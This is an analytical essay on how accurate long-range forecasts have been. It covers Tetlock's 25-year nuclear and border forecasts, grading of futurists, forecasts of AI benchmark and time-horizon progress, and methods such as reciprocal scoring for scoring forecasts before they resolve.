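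The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 gave forecasters unusually clear feedback, because most of them had expected such results far too late. They could respond as the Canadian analysts did, by shifting all their forecasts in the same direction. That would mean bringing forward every date, even for developments that depend on factories and regulators. The traders who suddenly became so hopeful about P versus NP may have overreacted in this way. A narrower correction seems wiser, since most forecasters had been right that AI would have little effect so far on output and employment.

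## How accurate have forecasts ten or more years ahead been?

Some forecasters have predicted events up to 25 years ahead much better than chance, but they were mostly forecasting things that change slowly. Most old long-range forecasts are too vague to score. The best-known study of expert prediction contained very few forecasts more than five years ahead, so it is weak evidence that nobody can predict further than that, though it is sometimes cited as proof.

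### Expert Political Judgment

Between 1984 and 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a series of small forecasting tournaments, which he reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He recounts in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that 284 experts, including professors, officials and journalists, made about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. For a typical question, experts rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

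The experts barely beat a baseline that gave every outcome a one-third chance. They did worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same, and far worse than formal statistical models. They easily beat Berkeley undergraduates, a comparison that Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, says commentators rarely mention. Collins also relays an objection from the economist Bryan Caplan that the answer options helped the equal-chance baseline by leaving out absurd outcomes, such as growth of a million per cent.

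Experts were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them, and the most famous tended to do worse than their obscure colleagues. Style of thinking made more difference. "Hedgehogs", who applied one big theory to everything, did worse than "foxes", who combined many ideas and changed their minds more readily. When events surprised them, foxes made 59% of the revision to their beliefs that probability theory required, and hedgehogs made only 19%.

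Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out", but the decline was small. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) compares the scores. For forecasts one or two years ahead, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average, and their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes. For longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, the figures were 16 points and 13%. The experts were not very accurate over either period. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due by the time the book appeared, and no 25-year ones.

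### Bombs and borders, 25 years on

Tetlock had also asked a few people for forecasts 25 years ahead, and the last of these came due in 2022. The results appear in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023).

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would break away. The researchers left out implausible candidates such as Iceland, because including them would have made the forecasters look more accurate without showing any skill. Over 25 years, the change in question happened for 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions.

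Fifteen of the forecasters specialised in nuclear weapons and nine in borders or secession. The table compares their average Brier scores with those of the other participants and of two mechanical forecasts.

| Who or what made the forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other participants | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
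| The base rate for every country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| No change anywhere | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders and secession** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other participants | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| The base rate for every question | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No change anywhere | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The base-rate forecast is a demanding standard because it uses the frequencies that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. The nuclear specialists' penalty at 25 years was still only half that of the base-rate forecast. The border specialists did no better than anyone else on borders. Both groups' penalties there were about a third lower than the base rate's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years.

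Comparing each Brier score with the score from forecasting the base rate matters because Brier scores tend to worsen as the forecast horizon lengthens, even if skill doesn't. Few countries build a nuclear bomb within five years, so almost any low forecast gets a good score. More do so within 25 years, and the Brier score from forecasting the base rate rises from 0.02 to 0.10.

Another measure, which avoids most of this problem, is how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that didn't. Guessing would get this right half the time. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock and colleagues, reports that the nuclear specialists were right 98% of the time at five years and 97% at 25, while the other participants fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, accuracy dropped from 86% to about 75%.

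The result depends on very few events. Only three countries on the list went nuclear: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The specialists had given them chances of 71–75% within 25 years, compared with 51–54% from the others. The specialists also gave Iran 52%, and it has not openly become a nuclear power. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as though Iran had, the specialists' lead grew slightly. When they assumed a wider arms race that also included Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the lead shrank. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, but these overlap, so a forecaster who understood Pakistan in 1997 got credit for it three times.

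Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could not give any probability between zero and 10%. The researchers had deliberately chosen subjects that gave people a fair chance, and they attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The study is good evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead is possible, but it doesn't show how often it works.

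### Adding up risk over decades

The forecasters also had to work out how a risk accumulates. If the chance of an event is *f* in each five-year period and never changes, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

If the yearly chance of an event stays constant, a 20% chance over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. The participants raised their forecasts for longer periods, but those who started at 10% or more usually raised them too little. The nuclear specialists' forecasts came closest to matching a constant yearly chance. Someone who gives a 20% chance of AGI within five years and 30% within 25 may be making the same mistake, unless they have a reason to think the yearly chance will fall.

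Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, and it helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. This is encouraging for surveys of long-range opinion, although averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person, not those that come from a mistaken theory everyone shares.

In 1997 the participants also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat. The specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years and the others 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but a single attack would have reversed the ranking. Both groups gave about a 30% chance by 2047 and 40% by 2097, so trusting the specialists more wouldn't change a reader's estimate for those dates. Forecasters who play down a rare catastrophe will usually have the better record until it happens, whether or not they understand the risk.

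### Why distant forecasts can look more accurate

Public forecasting sites have far more data, though little of it covers ten years or more. Dillon (2021), in a study for Rethink Priorities, analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record forecasts on any topic. The average Brier score was 0.162 for predictions less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. Lower scores are better, so people apparently forecast the distant future better than the near future.

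The likely explanation is that people ask different questions about the distant future. A site might ask who will win next month's close election, but not who will win one in eight years. Its eight-year questions may instead be about dramatic changes that probably won't happen, which are easier to get right. The invented scores below show how this can hide a real loss of accuracy:

| | Six months ahead | Five years ahead |
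|---|---|---|
| Score on easy questions | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Score on hard questions | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Share of questions that are hard | 80% | 20% |
| Average score | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Forecasts of both kinds get worse the further ahead they are made, but the average improves because the mix of the two kinds changes. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Dillon points to evidence that it affects these data. On Metaculus, which has stricter rules for its questions, scores worsened slightly at longer range, from 0.151 to 0.169. But Dillon had only 798 questions from that site, and the mix may have changed there too.

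A fairer comparison follows the same questions over time. In the US intelligence tournaments of 2011–15, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance roughly 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125 days. This is compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, as Muehlhauser says in his notes for Open Philanthropy. But the data cover only about a year, so they are also compatible with a steep drop in the second year.

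On both sites, people overestimated how often events would happen, and this bias grew the further ahead they forecast. Dillon fitted a rough correction to the PredictionBook forecasts made more than five years ahead, which turns a 50% forecast into about 32%. Dillon doesn't put much faith in the exact figures, and the correction shouldn't be applied mechanically to other subjects. Many of the questions were about whether some striking event would occur, and people may have found it hard to give a plausible story a very low probability.

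### Old forecasts that nobody can grade

Muehlhauser looked for forecasts from past decades that had already come due, so that he wouldn't have to wait ten years for new results. He found many but learned little from them, because some were too vague and others were precise but hard to check. A 1964 study predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not define how accurate a forecast had to be. A 1980 forecast predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year.

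Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. A high success rate may only mean that the forecasts were easy. Tetlock could compare experts with random guessing because every question had a fixed set of answers, but few older studies allow that comparison. In most cases nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful.

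Open Philanthropy paid for a new study of several hundred old forecasts, but its grading rules caused further trouble. The study treated each forecast as a claim about when something would first happen:

- In 1975 someone predicted which antennas would make up the stations for communicating with deep space in 1985. The study marked this wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972.
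- In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which is fairly close, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the rate had reached 55% in 1985.
- Someone predicted that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. This was right, but it isn't a prediction about when anything would happen.

Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. Its list of forecasts is still useful to anyone willing to grade them again.

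### Were the futurists any good?

Karnofsky, who had worked with Muehlhauser at Open Philanthropy, took a simpler approach in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He chose them because they had thought seriously about technologies somewhat like AI and weren't famous merely for having been right. Arb did the work in about eight weeks.

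Karnofsky concluded on his blog Cold Takes that the three did about as well as one might expect of a reasonably thoughtful person trying something at random. He thinks forecasts of transformative AI are probably better bets than theirs. Even if the AI forecasts are only as good, he argues, people should give much more attention to the possibility that this century will be the most important in history.

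A few months later, the software engineer Dan Luu graded the predictions of other futurists and found their record quite bad. According to a summary by Linch (2022), Luu disagrees with Karnofsky and Arb and thinks this record counts against current attempts to plan for the distant future.

The two projects covered different people, so both verdicts could be right. But graders can also reach either verdict on the same predictions, depending on the choices they make. In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this incorrect, and a reader objected. The prediction looks excellent given that the first person reached space 12 years later, but it failed if Heinlein meant that ordinary people would travel in space.

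Gavin Leech, one of Arb's graders, often laughed at a claim and then realised it had come true under another name. One prediction was that doctors might correct some inherited diseases by altering genes, perhaps so that diabetics could make their own insulin. Gene therapy now exists for several inherited diseases, but most people with diabetes who need insulin still inject it, so whether the prediction counts as right depends on how strict the grader is.

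Suppose a futurist made 100 predictions, of which 30 were clearly right, 40 were clearly wrong and 30 were debatable. The success rate is 60% if the grader counts the debatable ones as right, 43% if the grader drops them and 30% if the grader counts them as wrong. We can't judge the futurist's skill from any of these figures without knowing how likely the predictions seemed at the time. Even 30% would be remarkable if an informed person would have given each prediction a 5% chance, while 60% would be poor if most of them had seemed very likely to come true.

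Whether a forecasting record is good enough also depends on how the predictions will be used, so Luu's conclusion and Karnofsky's conflict less than they seem to. A government shouldn't stake its whole budget on a prediction from someone who is right a third of the time, but it would be reckless to ignore that person's warning of a disaster.

### What stays predictable for decades?

Some quantities change slowly enough that simple projections work well. Among the forecasts Muehlhauser lists, one from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980. Another, from 1972, put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million in 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Forecasts of slowly changing quantities can look more impressive than they are. The carbon dioxide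 forecast was off by less than 3%, but the level in 1972 was already about 327, so the forecast overestimated the increase by roughly a quarter.

Events are harder to predict than quantities, but forecasters have had some success with nuclear proliferation. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, in a commentary that Tetlock and colleagues discuss, suggests that predictability depends on how regular the causes are. To build a bomb, a country needs certain materials and skills, and leaders who think the bomb is worth the sanctions. Specialists knew these conditions and could check which countries met them. Borders, however, move for many different reasons, so knowing about secession in Sudan doesn't help much in predicting whether Quebec will secede. Treisman adds that some effects are easier to predict over a long period than a short one. For example, economic development tends to make countries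 more democratic eventually, though not in any particular year.

Parts of the AI question resemble the predictable cases. The computing power used to train AI systems has grown fairly steadily for years, and chip factories and power stations take time to build, so forecasters can project its growth with some confidence, at least for a few years. But forecasting transformative AI also requires knowing how much computing power is enough and whether anything else is needed. The nuclear specialists could study countries that already had the bomb, whereas nobody has built AGI, so there is no tested list of what it requires.

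The nuclear forecasts also came from a period when the rate of change stayed low. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when base rates shift, and suspect that the best forecasters in a calm period may be especially vulnerable to such shifts. The rate at which people resolved famous conjectures also seemed slow and steady until AI changed it in 2026. If AI starts to speed up AI research, forecasts of transformative AI will face the same problem. Treisman's example suggests that forecasters may predict the direction of change better than its date, so it may be easier to predict that AI systems will become much more capable than to predict the decade in which they will transform society.

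## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Early predictions of human-level AI were mostly far too optimistic. Since about 2021, most forecasters have instead underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them. Forecasts of how people would use AI and react to it have been wrong in both directions.

### Always twenty years away

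In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 people whose deadlines for AI passed unmet, and all but one had expected too much too soon. Such a list can't show whether people are usually too hopeful, because it includes only missed deadlines. It would leave out somebody who said in 2022 that AI would need until 2040 to win gold at the mathematical olympiad, even though that forecast was also badly wrong.

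In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. If people keep making this prediction decade after decade, most of the early predictions must be wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that expert predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts.

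Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced the mistake to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that the public dataset didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. The correction removes one reason for ignoring AI researchers' forecasts, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, and they can't all be, since some contradict one another.

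Later surveys asked about nearer and more specific achievements. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Researchers who answered a similar survey in mid-2022 did worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that they expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT appeared a few months later.

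Researchers then changed their minds about the more distant future too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Some revision was reasonable after ChatGPT, but different wordings of the same question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. In the later survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after machines were expected to outperform humans at every task. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but it is hard to believe that many respondents had thought through such a long delay.

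### The first benchmark contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. The two most notable, according to his *AI forecasting two years in*, were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Forecasters gave a probability distribution over possible scores, so Steinhardt could check how likely they had thought the actual scores were.

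After a year, the true scores were in the far right tail of the forecasts, among results that forecasters had considered very unlikely. Steinhardt says that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress, though his evidence is only anecdotal. He therefore registered his own forecasts for MATH and MMLU in the next round. Forecasters underestimated progress again in 2023, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts did so by even more.

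A larger tournament on Metaculus suggests that forecasters didn't underestimate everything to do with AI. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' share prices, though this could have been chance.

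AI seems to have done better on tests than forecasters expected, but the evidence that the rest of the world has responded less than they expected is weak. One measure of computing power covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a given six months depends partly on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasting questions also closed before ChatGPT could have had much effect.

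### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament had four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, says the design rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

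The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests whether a system understands long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
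| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised the scores on all of them, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four. Had they been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The experts were less surprised, although their olympiad forecast still had a Brier score of 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters.

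Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology alone does not explain why they underestimated AI. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

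Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing changes or to extend the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, though "no change" would have been a terrible forecast for MATH. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat "no change", but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

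The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the short-run questions that had resolved with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the accuracy results don't help a reader choose between someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone and someone who thinks that absurd.

This could mean that the two kinds of forecast need different skills, but the test was weak. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little difference in skill to correlate with anything, and only a few of the questions were about AI. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

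### Forecasts for 2025

People who expected rapid progress did much better on benchmarks. The website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast 2025, and 421 people took part. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
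|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
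| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though respondents overestimated the SWE-Bench score. Their task was somewhat easier because OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened, which raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-Bench. Although respondents were more hopeful about AI than nearly anyone, they underestimated revenue by almost half. They also overestimated public concern threefold.

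Forecasters who expected human-level AI soonest predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Epoch AI points out that two forecasters can agree about next year's scores and disagree completely about what those scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, differ in this way.

Good median forecasts also don't show that the individual forecasters were well calibrated. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain various results. On one question, many of the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could make more than half of the readers right. Carlini could therefore tell two years before the questions resolved that his readers were overconfident (*Forecasting AI 2025 update*, 2025).

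### The panel and the time horizon

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have expected slower progress than the AI Digest's readers. At the end of 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. The miss is smaller than the dates suggest. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and that the earlier leading models had already solved three between them.

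The panel also forecasts the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives the systems software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in time for a person, at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

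The panellists could have forecast better by extending the recent trend. Time horizons had lately been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, they would double twice between April and December, from 1.5 hours to 6. The panel's medians implied little more than one doubling. Todd, a panellist, did forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

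METR's doubling time is more trustworthy than the time horizons themselves. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The Mythos result could therefore correspond to anything from about 1.3 to 7 hours of human work. This doesn't affect how the panel's forecasts are scored, because they were about METR's published number, but it matters to an employer who wants to know what the model can do.

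The panel's superforecasters seem to have learned from earlier misses. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2037 for the public. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, is 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050.

### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, though slightly in Todd's view. When they promised something in six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked fairly well.

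The leaders look far worse when their predictions are held to strict deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, only the prediction of an olympiad gold medal came true. The failures include Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by then. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a complete failure in the ledger but as nearly right by Todd's method. Todd's method is more useful for estimating when something will happen, but it is easy to apply too generously. Another failure, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, would still count as wrong with an allowance of a few months.

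*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it makes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 happened at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%, which means that a year of progress in the scenario takes about 16 months in reality.

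The overall figure combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. The best SWE-Bench score rose from 72% to only 74.5% by the middle of 2025, when the scenario predicted 85%. Progress in coding time horizons was on schedule compared with the forecasters' model, but a third slower than predicted compared with the graph they originally published, which contained an error. Averaging within categories first gives an overall figure of 58–66%, while weighting every prediction equally gives 75% or 84%.

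A pace of 75% is a good result for a scenario that many people considered outlandish. Todd adds that *AI 2027* described the course of events its writers thought most likely, but that their median dates were later, so they expected actual progress to be somewhat slower.

Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 65% pace to revise the scenario's later dates. In *AI 2027*, AI systems go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff also slows. But this projection applies a rate measured during ordinary AI progress to a period in which AI systems take over AI research. The most relevant early evidence is how much AI was already speeding up that research, and Lifland and Kokotajlo found that this speedup was behind the scenario.

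### When the trend changes

Extending a trend would have beaten most forecasters, but they had to choose which trend to extend. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fade. He often forecast an outcome halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

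Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examines. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a more skeptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these measures have no natural units. It also argues that because people design benchmarks around the models of the day, two measures can show the same acceleration for the same spurious reason.

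Signs of another change in trend appeared in November 2026. Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining, and their loss measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected a year of progress at the new rate to take about seven years.

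The faster decline may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commentator on LessWrong, thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that once it solved the problem, it applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. If so, the slope since February would be a poor guide to 2027. This explanation seems plausible for one company's data, and data from other companies could test it. Anthropic published a loss curve on 4 December, though Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write software.

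The break has not appeared in broader measures of capability either. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how much they gain from longer outputs, so better prediction need not produce an equal gain in performance.

### Do benchmark errors say anything about transformative AI?

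The blogger Scott Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work in other fields seem to fail there. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he reports that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. Some of the specialists he consulted doubt that there is an anomaly to explain. A run of misses is weaker evidence of bias if the same few advances caused most of them.

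The panel's time-horizon forecasts implied progress at roughly half the actual rate. If this bias is real and the experts made the same mistake about AGI, the 24 years between 2026 and their median date of 2050 would shrink to 12, moving the date to 2038. This calculation assumes that they chose 2050 by forecasting benchmark progress and picking the year when it would be enough for AGI. An expert who expects AI to pass every benchmark soon but still be unable to run a company has no reason to move their AGI date if AI passes the benchmarks early.

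Some evidence supports that expert's view. In November METR gave AI systems tasks that need judgement. The systems designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RE-Bench, on which AI now beats the human baseline, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once.

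Revenue is evidence on the other side, since forecasters have underestimated it as badly as any test.

Forecasting shows how a suspect benchmark can still point to a real ability. ForecastBench compares AI systems with skilled human forecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes the panel's superforecasters warning that the benchmark would overstate AI's ability, because it uses human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024 and many of its questions depend mainly on data. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity. But AI systems were also doing well in live competition, where those complaints don't apply. In August, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville had written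 that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

The record therefore gives some reason to expect transformative AI sooner than the panel does, but not to shorten every timeline by the same factor. Forecasters tended to overestimate progress on things that need more than a better model. Capturing carbon dioxide requires building facilities, and replacing radiologists requires hospitals to change how they work. The failed predictions about deployment matter more than the benchmark misses if transformative AI requires rebuilding much of the economy, and less if it mostly requires software.

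### A good record on technology, a poor one on politics

In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (December 2026), Cleo Nardo argues that forecasters who earned their reputations by predicting AI's capabilities are about to lose their advantage. They did well by taking steady trends seriously even when the implications sounded like science fiction. Nardo thinks that politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture will increasingly decide how AI turns out, and that nobody can predict whether the United States and China will negotiate by extrapolating a graph.

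The main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then act as agents, and he got the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024 right. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, AI systems that changed people's political views, and an internet split into ideological camps, one of them Christian. The propaganda was milder than he feared, the internet didn't split, and he says he was probably wrong about persuasion. *AI 2027* also wrongly predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026; DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

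Nardo selected a small sample of hits and misses, from one forecaster and his colleagues, to make a point. But the AI Digest survey supports the argument, because people who forecast benchmarks well expected far more public concern about AI than there was. Tetlock's 25-year results also support it, because specialists could predict which countries would build nuclear weapons but not which borders would move.

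Nardo also argues that forecasts are becoming less precise, because *AI 2027* comes with wide ranges of dates while the 2021 story described a single future. This argument is less convincing, because telling a single story doesn't show that the writer was sure of it, and giving a wide range may be an improvement.

If Nardo is right, one might turn instead to superforecasters, who earned their record largely on geopolitical questions, but they and the general public underestimated AI the most. How governments respond to AI will depend partly on what it can do at the time, and no group in these contests has yet shown that it can forecast both AI capabilities and politics.

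## Can forecasts be scored before the outcome is known?

Nobody can give a forecast about 2050 a Brier score until 2050. In the meantime, researchers can reward people for careful long-range forecasts and test those people on nearer or past events. These methods encourage forecasters to work hard and sometimes expose bad reasoning, but they don't directly measure how accurate a distant forecast is.

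### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting one another. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose the following procedure:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
2. Ask everyone the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.
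3. Pay each forecaster according to how close their answer is to the other team's median.

Organisers can pay out as soon as the forecasts are in, but forecasters have no obvious reason to try to find the true answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these numbers wins if all three choose it, so they might all settle on zero.

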